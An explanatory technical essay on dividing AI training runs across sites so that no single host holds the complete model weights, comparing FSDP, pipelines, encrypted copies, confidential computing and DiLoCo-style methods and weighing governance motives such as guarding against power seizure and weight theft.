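# Splitting an AI training run across sites so that no site holds the complete model weights

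## What a training run contains and why one might divide it

A large AI model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run starts with random weights, adjusts them over weeks or months, and produces a file of weights that anyone with access can copy. Anyone who has that file, knows the architecture (which operation uses which weights), and has enough chips can run the model.

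Developers have traditionally trained each model inside one data centre, but a run can also span several sites. A site is one data centre or group of machines under one host's physical control. Each site can keep a replica, a complete copy of the weights, and the sites can average their replicas occasionally. This gives every host the whole model. Alternatively, each site can keep only a shard, a part of the weights that cannot run as the whole model, and the sites pass intermediate results to one another. Sharding can prevent every host from having the whole model, a property called weight denial.

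### One step of training

Training repeats one short cycle, often hundreds of thousands of times. For a language model, each cycle begins with the chips reading a batch of text, which software has already cut into tokens (words or fragments of words).

1. In the forward pass the tokens enter the first layer as lists of numbers. Each layer combines its input with its own weights and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results are the activations. The last layer yields a probability for every token that could come next.
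2. The chips compute the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model predicted the text. For T tokens it is −(1/T) Σ log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that really followed.
3. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and applies the chain rule of calculus. It produces a gradient for every weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. To do its share, a layer needs its own weights, the activations from its forward pass and the gradient that arrives from the layer after it.
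4. The optimizer, the rule for changing the weights, moves each one a little against its gradient. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight (one of recent gradients, one of their squares) and scales each move by them. Those averages are the optimizer state.

The sizes below are for a model with 10 billion weights, such as INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), INTELLECT-1 learned from a trillion tokens, and its training took about 6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, with twice as many in the backward pass as in the forward pass. The sizes are calculated from common settings, not taken from INTELLECT-1's own records. They assume that the chips calculate with 16-bit weights, that the optimizer keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, that each layer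 passes on about 4,000 numbers per token, and that a batch holds a million tokens.

| Contents | When they exist | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit working copy | Throughout the run | 20 GB |
| Weights, 32-bit copy | Throughout the run | 40 GB |
| Optimizer state | Throughout the run | 80 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | From the backward pass to the update | 20 GB |
| Activations between two layers | From the forward pass to the backward pass | 8 KB per token, 8 GB per batch |
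| Training data | One batch at a time | 4 MB per batch, 4 TB in all |

The activations inside the layers take up many times as much memory as those at one boundary, so engineers process a batch in slices and free memory after each one. The optimizer state, the largest lasting item, matters for continuing the run, but a thief who only wants to use the model can ignore it and take the 20 GB working copy, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

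### Many chips, one host

Weights, optimizer state and gradients together take up 160 GB in this example, twice the memory of an 80 GB H100, the Nvidia chip used to train many recent models. Time is the harder limit. A chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a good rate for an H100, would need almost five years to do INTELLECT-1's arithmetic. Training larger models is far beyond the capacity of any single chip. Meta trained its 400-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, according to *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (Long, 2024).

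Developers therefore routinely divide the work among chips, and they often divide the weights too. A common technique, Fully Sharded Data Parallel, gives each chip a shard of every layer. Each chip then gathers the missing shards from the others when its calculation needs them (Long, 2024, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*).

Splitting the weights across chips in one building does not keep them from the building's host, who controls every chip, the cables between them and the disks on which the run saves its progress. Collecting 16,000 shards within one building is a routine file operation. A division restricts access to the complete weights only if it places parts of the model on machines that different hosts control.

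A training run can also span several buildings without being split so that no site holds the complete weights. One reason to spread out is electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that five gigawatts are hard to find in one place, and that using several smaller facilities eases the problem. Conference slides by Kryś, Sharma and Egan name GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as runs that combined several data centres. But a company that owns all the buildings still owns all the weights. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this kind of run distributed, and uses "decentralised" for runs that draw on contributions from a community. The distinction is based on who supplies the chips and doesn't specify whether each supplier holds a replica of the model or only a shard.

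### Bandwidth and latency

When a training run is split across sites, the sites have to exchange data over long links, and both the bandwidth and the latency of those links matter. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second, and latency is the delay before a given piece of data arrives. Adding bandwidth does not by itself reduce latency, just as adding a second ferry to a route doubles the number of cars that can cross in a day but does not shorten the crossing.

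Spending more money gets more bandwidth. Long compares a standard internet connection, at about 100 megabytes per second, with specialised data-centre cabling, which is 2,000 times faster at 200 gigabytes per second. His internet figure is high for households, since Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) per second. Sending the 20 GB working copy of the example model would take a tenth of a second on the data-centre link, a little over three minutes at Long's internet speed and about 45 minutes from a home.

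Distance sets a minimum latency that no amount of spending can reduce. Light in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre. London and New York are some 5,600 kilometres apart, so a signal between them takes at least 28 milliseconds one way and 56 milliseconds for a round trip. Indirect cable routes and equipment delays add to these times. Across a hall 100 metres long, a signal takes about half a microsecond one way.

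Whether a 56-millisecond round trip matters depends on how often the calculation has to stop and wait for one. In a run of a million steps, waiting for one round trip per step adds a tolerable 16 hours in total, while waiting for a hundred per step adds 65 days. The methods for dividing a model differ enormously in how many round trips they wait for per step and in how much data they send each time.

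### The political motive

Complete replicas are easier to train at a distance than a model whose weights are split across sites. The political reason to split the weights anyway is to prevent anyone from copying or running a very capable model alone. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, assesses the risk that a small group, or even one person, uses such systems to seize power. It identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to try, and lists an AI workforce loyal only to institutional leaders as a risk factor.

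Forethought recommends security that holds even against a project's own senior executives. It also wants developers to share capabilities with several independent stakeholders so that no small group has exclusive access. Sharing access prevents a monopoly, but each party can still misuse the model on its own. Splitting the weights prevents this, because each party holds only one shard and can't use the model without the others. Splitting also limits theft, because an intruder at one site can steal only that site's shard.

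A host that can block misuse can also block legitimate use, and losing the only copy of a shard stops the whole run. States that worry about being shut out may see this power to block as the purpose of the arrangement, while a developer in a hurry will see it as a source of delays.

### The commercial motive

The commercial case comes mainly from Pluralis Research, the company for which Alexander Long writes. His scheme, Protocol Learning, would let many small owners of chips together train models that only the largest firms can afford today. He thinks volunteers would not supply enough computing power. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, while Meta's planned chip purchases for 2024 came to roughly 300 times that. (Epoch AI puts the Folding@home peak at twice Long's figure, which would still leave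 a ratio of roughly 150.) Long therefore proposes to pay contributors in fractions of the model itself. Each contributor would earn credentials in proportion to the work done, and users of the finished model would have to buy those credentials.

The scheme fails if anyone can extract the complete weights. Long explains that a tightly connected cluster runs a model more cheaply than a scattered network does, so whoever took the weights could undercut the people who paid for the training. A single dishonest participant is enough, which rules out every method that gives each participant a replica. Shards are compatible with the scheme because a machine that holds one layer needs only the activations and gradients that reach it, not the weights of other layers. Long concedes that this probably works only for large models, where each machine holds a small fraction of the whole.

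Long makes two fair objections to paying people in cash: it requires a sponsor with a great deal of capital, and people who earn a fixed rate per operation have no stake in the quality of the model. Cash also would not remove the need for secrecy. The sponsor would need it instead, because its product would sit on strangers' machines. The case for secrecy is weaker for a few known companies under contract, since they can sue one another, but Long's design deliberately does without contracts.

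*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, puts the requirement in economic terms. The model must be excludable, meaning that people can use it only through the network that trained it. The paper measures this by the ratio C(M′)/C(M), where C(M) is the computation the network used to train its model and C(M′) is the computation an attacker must use, through taking part and extra training, to obtain an equally good one. If the ratio is very low, a small group has the resources to steal the model, and the business fails. The code and the training data can stay public.

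A commercial network can therefore tolerate a leak that is expensive to exploit. A coalition of governments may not be able to, because a government that seizes a site may care far more about time than about cost. Both need the same kind of split, but a coalition would consist of a few known members with large data centres, and it could lease dedicated fibre between them. Long has to plan for strangers on ordinary internet connections, some of whom will rejoin under false names.

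### Proposals to split custody among states

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) notes that parties who pool data, computing resources or talent may want to govern the resulting model together and share its profits. It points to cryptographic tools for doing this but does not explain how to split a model.

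*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) urges mid-sized powers to build advanced models together, with a few core facilities and some training spread over data centres in different countries, but it does not call for splitting the weights. It leaves the founding members to choose whether to license the models, run them from a central body or release them openly. Its technical example of cooperation, a Franco-British project on federated learning, protects each country's data but would not protect the weights, because federated learning commonly gives every participant a copy of the model.

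Of these proposals, only Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) divides the weights among states. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people.) The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and half of the computing capacity. The project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the founding members, if this proves technically feasible. Decryption would need the consent of two-thirds of them. The stated purpose is to guard against an American takeover of the data centres once AGI exists. The note is presented as work in progress, with many of its specifics expected to be wrong.

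An endnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same text, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing or something similar. Shamir's method hides a secret as the constant term of a random polynomial and gives each party one point on the curve. For a six-of-nine rule, the polynomial has degree five, so any six points determine it and five reveal nothing about the secret. In practice, one would encrypt the weights and split only the short key among the parties.

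This protects a stored file well, but it does not settle how to train the model. Chips cannot run tokens through a point on Shamir's curve as they would through a layer. If six members combine their points at a data centre to continue training, the host of that data centre has the complete weights, which the plan is meant to prevent. Cryptographers can compute on shared secrets without reassembling them, but *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) cites a computational overhead of more than 24 times for secure multiparty computation and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption. The paper rules out both for training large networks. Forethought does not say how to divide the model for training. It does propose kill switches in the data centres, accessible to the leadership of every founding member, but these cannot recover a copy of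 the weights that has already been taken elsewhere.

In 2018, Martic and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, specified where to split a model between two parties. In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs her layer and sends the activations to Bob, who completes the forward pass and computes the loss. Bob then runs the backward pass as far as the boundary between their layers and sends the gradients to Alice, who finishes it. Neither can train or run the model without the other. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed model splitting as an open problem with little prior work.

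The example concerns parties in general. If it were applied to Forethought's nine states, with each state holding a different block of layers, every state would have a veto, whereas Forethought asks for the consent of only six. To restore the two-thirds rule, several states would have to hold the same layers, so that any six states together had the whole model but no five did.

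## What it means for a site not to hold the complete weights

A developer could truthfully say that no machine in a training run holds the whole model, even though every host could copy all of it. A definition of weight denial therefore has to specify what counts as a machine, what counts as holding, the length of the observation period, and which hosts might work together.

### Four conditions

Weight denial applies to whole sites rather than individual chips. A host controls every machine in its building, so a site holds all the weights stored across its machines.

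Denial has to cover weights in use as well as weights at rest. Weights at rest sit on a disk or in memory between calculations, while weights in use pass through a chip's memory as it calculates. A site that stores only a tenth of a model may still load all of it, one layer after another, in every training step, and its host can copy each layer as it passes. The host may also be able to work out the trained weights without seeing them. If it knows the random starting weights and receives every later update, it can add the updates to the starting weights to get the current ones.

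Whether a site holds the complete weights depends on everything it receives over the whole run, because the host can keep a copy of anything that reaches its machines. Parts that arrive months apart can add up to a full set. They fit together less well than parts from the same training step, because the weights changed in between, but the host may be able to fix this with some further training.

Finally, hosts can pool the parts they hold. The sites collectively hold the complete weights however the model is divided, so the useful figure is the smallest number of sites that together have the whole model.

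Suppose the weights are divided into blocks, and let H(s) be the set of blocks that, over the whole run, site s stores, loads or can calculate from what it receives. The run has weight denial if no single H(s) contains every block. The coalition threshold k is the smallest number of sites whose sets together contain every block, so weight denial means that k is at least 2. A run can meet this minimum standard even if one site lacks only one layer out of eighty, and that site's host might be able to train a replacement for the missing layer.

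Setting k to a chosen value can require splitting the model into many blocks and storing each block at several sites. Forethought's proposal would let any six of nine member states unlock the model, but no five. If the states held blocks of weights instead of shares of a key, every group of five would have to lack at least one block. Two different groups of five could not lack the same block, because together they include at least six states, and any six must hold the whole model. Nine states can form 126 groups of five, so the model would need at least 126 blocks, each held by the four states outside one of those groups. With blocks of equal size, each state would store four-ninths of the model. Many large models have fewer than 126 layers, so some blocks would have to split layers, and four states would have to keep their copies of each block identical throughout training.

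### Fully sharded data parallelism

In ordinary data parallelism, every chip holds the complete model and processes different training examples (*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, 2026). The chips combine their gradients before each update, so their copies of the model stay identical. Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) divides the data in the same way, but each chip stores only a shard of the weights, gradients and optimizer state.

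*PyTorch FSDP* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes software that groups a model's layers into units. Before running a unit, each chip gathers the unit's missing shards from the other chips. It runs the unit on its own data and then frees the borrowed shards. In the backward pass, the chips gather the shards again and sum their gradients, and each chip keeps only the part for its own shard. A chip therefore needs room for its shard plus the largest unit. For a 10-billion-weight model with 40 equal layers, each its own unit, spread over 16 chips, each chip needs 1.25 GB for its shard and 0.5 GB for the gathered unit, using 16-bit weights.

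Using FSDP to divide a model among the chips of one site meets none of the conditions. For example, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a training run that used FSDP inside each machine and DiLoCo, a method that occasionally averages complete replicas, between machines. Each machine had eight chips, and each chip exchanged updates over the internet only with chips in other machines that were responsible for the same shard. No chip stored more than about an eighth of the model between calculations, but every machine held all of it, and a new participant could download the full training state from any one active machine.

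Running FSDP across sites is a more misleading case, because each site stores only part of the weights but receives the rest in every step. With ten sites, each stores a tenth, so an inspector who looked only at the disks would conclude that the setup achieved weight denial. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced the method FSDP builds on, states that each process has to receive the parameters of all the other partitions during the forward pass. A host can therefore copy the entire model in one step, and the parts fit together because they all come from that same step.

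The only safeguard is that the software frees the borrowed shards after use, and the host controls the machine that runs it. The host could keep the weights with little change to the code. PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024), the documentation for a widely used training library, describes a setting that makes chips keep the gathered weights in memory until the backward pass. The same setting can instead spread the gathered weights over a smaller group of chips, such as those in one machine, so each machine holds a complete set between the forward and backward passes. Both are ordinary ways to reduce network traffic.

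Stretched FSDP is also slow over long links. *ZeRO* puts the traffic for full sharding at three times the size of the model per step, compared with twice for ordinary data parallelism. For the example model's 20 GB working copy, each participant would transfer about 60 GB per step, which takes ten minutes at 100 MB per second. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) calls full sharding inefficient on low-bandwidth systems for this reason.

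Zhao and colleagues contrast two ways of calculating with divided weights: the chips can send activations to wherever the weights are, or send weights to wherever the data is. Only sending activations can deny a site the weights in use. FSDP sends weights because the next layer's weights do not depend on the current layer's result, so they can be sent while the chip is still calculating. Activations cannot be sent until they have been calculated, and the next calculation has to wait for them to arrive. That wait is much longer across an ocean than inside a building. Denying a site the weights therefore means giving up the method that hides communication delay more easily.

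### Pipelines

Pipeline parallelism splits the model into stages at layer boundaries, and only activations and their gradients pass between them. A site loads only the weights of its own stages, so whether it holds the complete weights depends on which stages it hosts.

A site can hold several stages without breaking weight denial, as long as it lacks at least one. If four sites each run two of the eight equal stages in a pipeline, each site holds a quarter of the model, and all four are needed to assemble it. The limit has to apply to whoever controls the machines. Long and colleagues worry about a participant who joins an open network under several names and collects a different stage under each. A treaty among states could name the data centres, which would make this harder, but it would still have to count two centres under one operator as a single site.

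Developers often run several copies of a pipeline in parallel, to process more data and to survive failures. The copies of a given stage share their updates, so they have the same weights. This means a site can hold the complete model without running all of any one pipeline. For example, a site that runs stages 1 and 2 of one four-stage pipeline and stages 3 and 4 of another has the weights for all four stages. A run with several pipelines keeps the complete weights off every site only if each site lacks at least one stage, counting the stages it runs across all the pipelines.

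Redundancy also makes collusion easier. Take two copies of a four-stage pipeline and four sites with room for two stages each:

- If each site runs both copies of one stage, all four hosts must collude to obtain the model, but the loss of any site stops the whole run.
- If two sites run stages 1 and 2 and the other two run stages 3 and 4, the run survives the loss of any one site, but two hosts are enough to obtain the model.

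Splitting the model into smaller pieces could raise the threshold in the second arrangement to three, but not to four, because if the run can continue after losing any one site, the remaining three must together hold all the weights. In general, a run across n sites that can lose any f of them without losing weights has a coalition threshold of at most n − f.

A site that rotates from stage to stage passes at every instant and fails over the run. Long and colleagues calculate the risk for a network that assigns machines to stages at random. An attacker controls a fraction p of the machines, the model has S stages, and each stage has R replicas. After T rounds of assignment, the probability that the attacker has had every stage at least once is

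[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S.

They simplify this to (pRT)^S and conclude that an attack can succeed once T reaches about 1/(pR). This approximation overestimates the chance of success in early rounds. With p = 0.001, R = 10 and S = 20, it predicts success after about 100 rounds, when the full formula gives a probability of only 0.01%. But the probability rises to 87% after 500 rounds and 99.9% after 1,000, and training can last for far more rounds than that.

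The simplest remedy, which Long and colleagues also suggest, is to keep each machine at the stage where it started. They go further and alter the weights periodically so that parts from different times do not fit together. A few known sites could agree on a fixed assignment before the run, but they would need to plan for outages, because a site that takes over a failed neighbour's stage can keep those weights even after it hands the work back. A coalition that wants to stay above a given threshold should therefore choose the stand-in for every site in advance and count the stand-in's extra stages as if it had held them from the start.

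### An encrypted full copy

Each site could store a complete encrypted copy of the model instead of a part of it, with the key split among several parties using Shamir's secret sharing. This keeps the weights from a site only while they stay encrypted, because a site that decrypts them for ordinary training has the whole model from then on.

Confidential computing is meant to let a site run the model without letting its host read it. The processor and the AI chips isolate the memory in which the model runs, encrypt the links between them, and produce a signed record of the software they loaded, called an attestation. The key holders could check this record and release their shares only to software they have approved. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a 10 to 13% loss of speed when training on eight Nvidia B200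 chips in one machine. They did not measure traffic between machines, which a large run would need, and they work for Confidential.ai, which gives them an interest in reporting a low figure. They also assumed that the hardware was secure. The key holders would have to trust that the approved software does not leak the weights, that the chips resist a host who has physical possession of them for months, and that Intel and Nvidia, whose signatures anchor the attestation, have left no backdoor. Both firms are American, which is a problem for a plan like Forethought's, meant to guard against an American takeover.

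Cryptography can avoid that reliance on hardware by never decrypting the weights. In secure multiparty computation, two parties can each hold a random-looking number for every weight, and only the sum of the two numbers reveals the weight. Each party can do additions on its own, but multiplications and most other operations require the parties to exchange messages. The weights stay secret only if the parties do not collude. Fully homomorphic encryption allows calculation directly on encrypted numbers but requires far more arithmetic.

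Neither is close to practical for training large models. In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) tested BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights, on inputs of 128 tokens. Over simulated long-distance links, multiparty computation took between 38 and 301 seconds to process a single input, including preparation. Processing 128 inputs together was much faster per input, but even with a link of 50 gigabytes per second, the best rate was 0.28 inputs per second. At that rate, the two test machines, each with one graphics chip, would take almost 900 years to run INTELLECT-1's trillion training tokens through BERT-Base once. That counts only the forward pass, and BERT-Base is about 90 times smaller than INTELLECT-1. With readable weights, a single H100 could do all of INTELLECT-1's training in about five years.

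In the same study, homomorphic encryption took an estimated 149 seconds per input, with only the user's data encrypted and the weights left readable. Training is harder. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) cites an experiment in which eight graphics chips took 67.1 hours to train a two-layer model for one pass over 8,551 examples, and it calls direct encrypted fine-tuning of a model with 1.7 billion weights computationally prohibitive. *SoK* (2025), a survey of ways to limit the data that machine learning exposes, reports that homomorphic training is still limited to simple models such as logistic regression and shallow networks.

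### Verdicts

In the table, "yes" means that no site has all of the usable weights. The last column gives the smallest number of sites that could put the whole model together, where n is the number of sites in the run.

| Arrangement | Denied at rest | Denied in use | Denied over time | Sites needed to assemble the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSDP inside one site | No | No | No | 1 |
| FSDP stretched across n sites | Yes | No | No | 1 |
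| Pipeline with several stages per site, each stage at one site only | Yes | Yes | Yes | All n |
| Replicas of different stages at one site, covering every stage | No | No | No | 1 |
| Replicas of different stages, with at least one stage missing from every site | Yes | Yes | Yes | At least 2, fewer where more sites share stages |
| Site that rotates through every stage | Yes | Yes | No | 1, given enough time |
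| Encrypted full copy, decrypted on ordinary chips for training | Yes, until decryption | No | No | 1, once enough key holders consent |
| Encrypted full copy, decrypted only inside confidential hardware | Yes | Only if the hardware and approved software are secure | Only if they stay secure | 1, if its host defeats the hardware or enough key holders give it the key |

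## Methods in which every site keeps a full copy

Most decentralised training gives every site a full copy of the model, as Epoch AI points out. This rules out weight denial. These methods need far less communication than any other, but the way they reduce it cannot be applied directly to a split model.

### Ordinary data parallelism

In ordinary data parallelism, the sites must combine their gradients at every step. They use an all-reduce, which gives every site the same sum or average.

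One common way to do this is to arrange the R sites in a ring and cut each gradient into R pieces. In each of the first R − 1 rounds, every site passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. Each site then has one piece that includes everyone's contribution. In another R − 1 rounds, the sites pass the finished pieces around the ring. A site sends one piece per round, so for a gradient of N numbers it sends

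2(R − 1) × N/R = 2N(1 − 1/R)

numbers per step and receives just as many. Two sites send N numbers each, and with many sites the figure approaches 2N. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, use the same expression as the minimum traffic for an all-reduce. They put the time it takes at no less than 2N(1 − 1/R)/W + ε, where W is the bandwidth and ε the latency.

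With 20 GB of gradients, as in the example model, each of eight sites would send 35 GB at every step. Epoch AI calculates that if DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, were trained this way over typical home connections, each update would take about eight days and the full run of 235,000 updates would take 5,000 years.

### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced this traffic by letting each site train alone for hundreds of steps at a time. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, works in rounds. Round t begins with a set of shared weights, θ(t−1), and has five stages:

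1. Each site i copies the shared weights into its own working replica, θᵢ.
2. The site takes H inner steps on its own portion of the data. It uses AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The optimizer state stays at the site.
3. The site subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get its pseudo-gradient, Δᵢ = θ(t−1) − θᵢ.
4. The k sites average their pseudo-gradients with an all-reduce: Δ = (1/k) Σ Δᵢ. They do not communicate at any other point in the round.
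5. Each site takes one outer step with Nesterov momentum. It updates a running total of past changes, v(t) = μv(t−1) + Δ, and then sets the shared weights to θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η(Δ + μv(t)).

Here η is the outer learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and μ sets how much past rounds count. Momentum reinforces changes that recur from round to round and dampens those that keep reversing. With η = 1 and μ = 0, the outer step is plain averaging. For example, if a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94, it becomes 0.92. Douillard and colleagues also tried an outer step without momentum and one with Adam, and both performed poorly.

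In Douillard and colleagues' main test of DiLoCo, eight workers trained a partly trained model of 150 million weights for 128 rounds of 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 15.02. Data parallelism with the same computation and number of steps reached 15.30, while communicating 500 times as often. This comparison favors DiLoCo, because the data-parallel run used batches eight times the normal size, and Charles and colleagues later found that large batches quickly make data parallelism worse. When Douillard and colleagues used the same computation for eight times as many normal-sized steps, data parallelism beat DiLoCo with a perplexity of 14.72, but training took eight times as long.

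The average rate at which each site has to send data, in bits per second, is

2(1 − 1/k) × N × b / (H × t),

where N is the number of weights, b the bits per number and t the seconds per step. Doubling H halves the traffic, and the loss of quality is small: in the same study, perplexity was only 2.9% higher with H = 1,000 than with H = 50.

A link that only matches this average rate would be too slow, because in plain DiLoCo the chips sit idle while the sites exchange data. To keep the chips busy for a fraction u of the time, the link has to be u/(1 − u) times as fast as the average, which is 19 times for 95%. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model with 10 billion weights, 0.8 seconds per step and H = 100. The link needed 1.4 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy half the time and 23.3 gigabits per second to keep them busy 95% of the time.

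Latency hardly matters. With H = 500, the sites synchronise 2,000 times in a run of a million steps, so waiting for a London–New York round trip each time adds less than two minutes in total, compared with 16 hours if they synchronised at every step. A ring of eight sites has to pass 14 messages one after another at each synchronisation, but even if every link crossed the Atlantic, this would add only 13 minutes over the whole run.

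### Streaming DiLoCo

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, removed most of the idle time with three changes.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of three layers, which the sites synchronise at different times. Each fragment still trains for H steps between exchanges, so the total traffic is unchanged. For a 24-layer model, peak traffic falls to an eighth.

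The sites also continue training while a fragment is in transit. When the result arrives a few steps later, each site merges it with its own newer version, for example by averaging the two. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%.

Finally, they shortened each number in the pseudo-gradient to four bits: one for the sign and three for the exponent. This rounds every number to a positive or negative power of two. The receiving site still adds the numbers in 32-bit precision. The experiments showed no loss of quality.

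The table gives their simulated bandwidth requirements for a model with 100 billion weights, 4.9 seconds per step and H = 100. The simulation ignores the speed of connections inside each data centre.

| Method | Gbit/s to keep chips busy 50% of the time | Gbit/s to keep chips busy 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 184.2 | 390.7 |
| DiLoCo | 3.0 | 49.4 |
| With staggered fragments | 2.4 | 11.0 |
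| With fragments and overlap | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| With fragments, overlap and 4-bit numbers | 0.5 | 1.1 |

They also trained a real model of one billion weights on 250 billion tokens, using two replicas. It reached a loss of 2.45, the same as with data parallelism, but the replicas exchanged only 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. Synchronising every 100 steps accounts for a factor of 100 in this 400-fold reduction, and the shorter numbers account for the remaining factor of four.

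The sites exchange one fragment of the model at a time, but each site stores and trains all the fragments, so dividing the model this way does not deny any site the complete weights. A DiLoCo site keeps two complete sets of weights, its working replica and the last shared version. The second set and the outer momentum together increase the memory needed for weights and optimizer state by two-thirds over ordinary data parallelism.

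### SparseLoCo

*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduces SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest entries of each update. Each site r keeps a store of changes it has not yet sent, eᵣ. At the end of a round it does the following:

1. It shrinks the store slightly and adds the new pseudo-gradient: eᵣ ← βeᵣ + Δᵣ.
2. It picks the k largest entries in the store, rounds them to a few bits and sends them with their positions.
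3. It subtracts what it sent from the store, so that smaller changes can build up until they are large enough to send.

Every site then averages the messages and updates the shared weights. The store carries over changes from earlier rounds, so it takes the place of momentum.

Suppose, for illustration, that a site sends one entry in a hundred, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for the position. That averages 0.14 bits per weight, compared with 4 in Streaming DiLoCo. The saving shrinks as more sites take part, because the sites pick different positions and, without a central server, each must download a separate list from every other site.

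Douillard and colleagues (2025) found that dropping entries from the pseudo-gradient hurt quality much more than rounding them did. SparseLoCo fares better, possibly because its store delays the smaller changes instead of discarding them. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained over the internet with SparseLoCo.

### Successors from 2026

In earlier versions of DiLoCo, a failure at one site can hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, lets each group of chips, called a learner, train at its own pace and exchange fragments with a central synchroniser. The synchroniser can proceed once a single learner has responded, but it waits briefly for more if there is time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens, and to those that did so in fewer steps.

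With eight learners and models of up to 9 billion weights, this method matched the quality of data parallelism. The team also simulated a run on 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. The chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for data parallelism that can continue without failed chips. The accompanying blog post, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), instead gives 27% for data parallelism, which is the paper's figure for a run that has to stop after every failure. The post also reports a more useful result from a real run, in which the team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

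The design creates more copies than plain DiLoCo. Every learner has a replica of the weights, the synchroniser keeps another set, and a learner that returns after a long failure copies its state from another learner. The extra copies aren't a problem for Google because it owns all the sites.

Two other methods from 2026 also keep replicas. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the sites' copies differ slightly instead of making them identical after every round. The sites mix older weights in the background and pause only to mix their latest pseudo-gradients. In its experiments, chips spent much less time idle and the models learned about as well as with DiLoCo. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) divides each replica among the chips of a group and reduces the data that groups send one another. In tests, it trained substantially faster than full synchronisation and reached a similar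 validation loss.

### The cost of adding replicas

When sites train separately, their copies of the model diverge. Douillard and colleagues (2025) found that the copies' pseudo-gradients were almost at right angles for most of training, so averaging them cancels much of what each site contributed. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explores whether techniques for combining separately trained models could reduce this cancellation.

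Charles and colleagues measured how the number of replicas affects DiLoCo's loss by training models of 35 million to 2.4 billion weights with one, two, four and eight replicas. They set H to 30 and kept the total amount of training data fixed at 20 tokens per weight. For the largest of these models, the loss rose from 2.317 with one replica to 2.351 with eight. Ordinary data parallelism reached 2.326, slightly worse than DiLoCo with one replica, which still benefits from the outer step. The increase in loss from using eight replicas instead of data parallelism shrank with model size, from 3.9% for the smallest model to 1.1% for the 2.4-billion-weight model. At 10 billion weights, the team tested at most four replicas, which did 0.3% worse than data parallelism.

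Epoch AI reads these results as a 1.5-fold loss of computation when going from one worker to eight. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to the loss supports a similar figure. For N weights and M replicas, it is

L ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116.

At 20 tokens per weight, computation grows with the square of N. Keeping the loss constant as M increases therefore multiplies the computation by M^(2 × 0.0116/0.0985), or about M^0.24. For eight replicas, the factor is 1.6. The measured losses at 2.4 billion weights imply a factor of only about 1.3, consistent with the smaller penalty for larger models.

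Epoch AI extrapolates to a sixfold penalty at 10,000 nodes, but that is far outside the range tested in these studies. A coalition of nine states would be close to the tested range. Synchronising less often than every 30 steps would add to the penalty, though Charles and colleagues found that this matters less for larger models.

In the original DiLoCo paper, perplexity improved slightly as the number of replicas rose from 8 to 64, which appears to contradict these results. But each extra replica in that experiment added computation and data. Charles and colleagues divided a fixed amount of data among more replicas, which is the fairer test of how much splitting a given run degrades the model.

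### Why the savings depend on replicas

DiLoCo's sites can communicate rarely because each can take many training steps alone. In a standard dense model, every token passes through every layer, so each step uses all the weights. A site that trains such a model alone must therefore hold a full copy, and a run in which no site holds all the weights cannot reduce communication this way.

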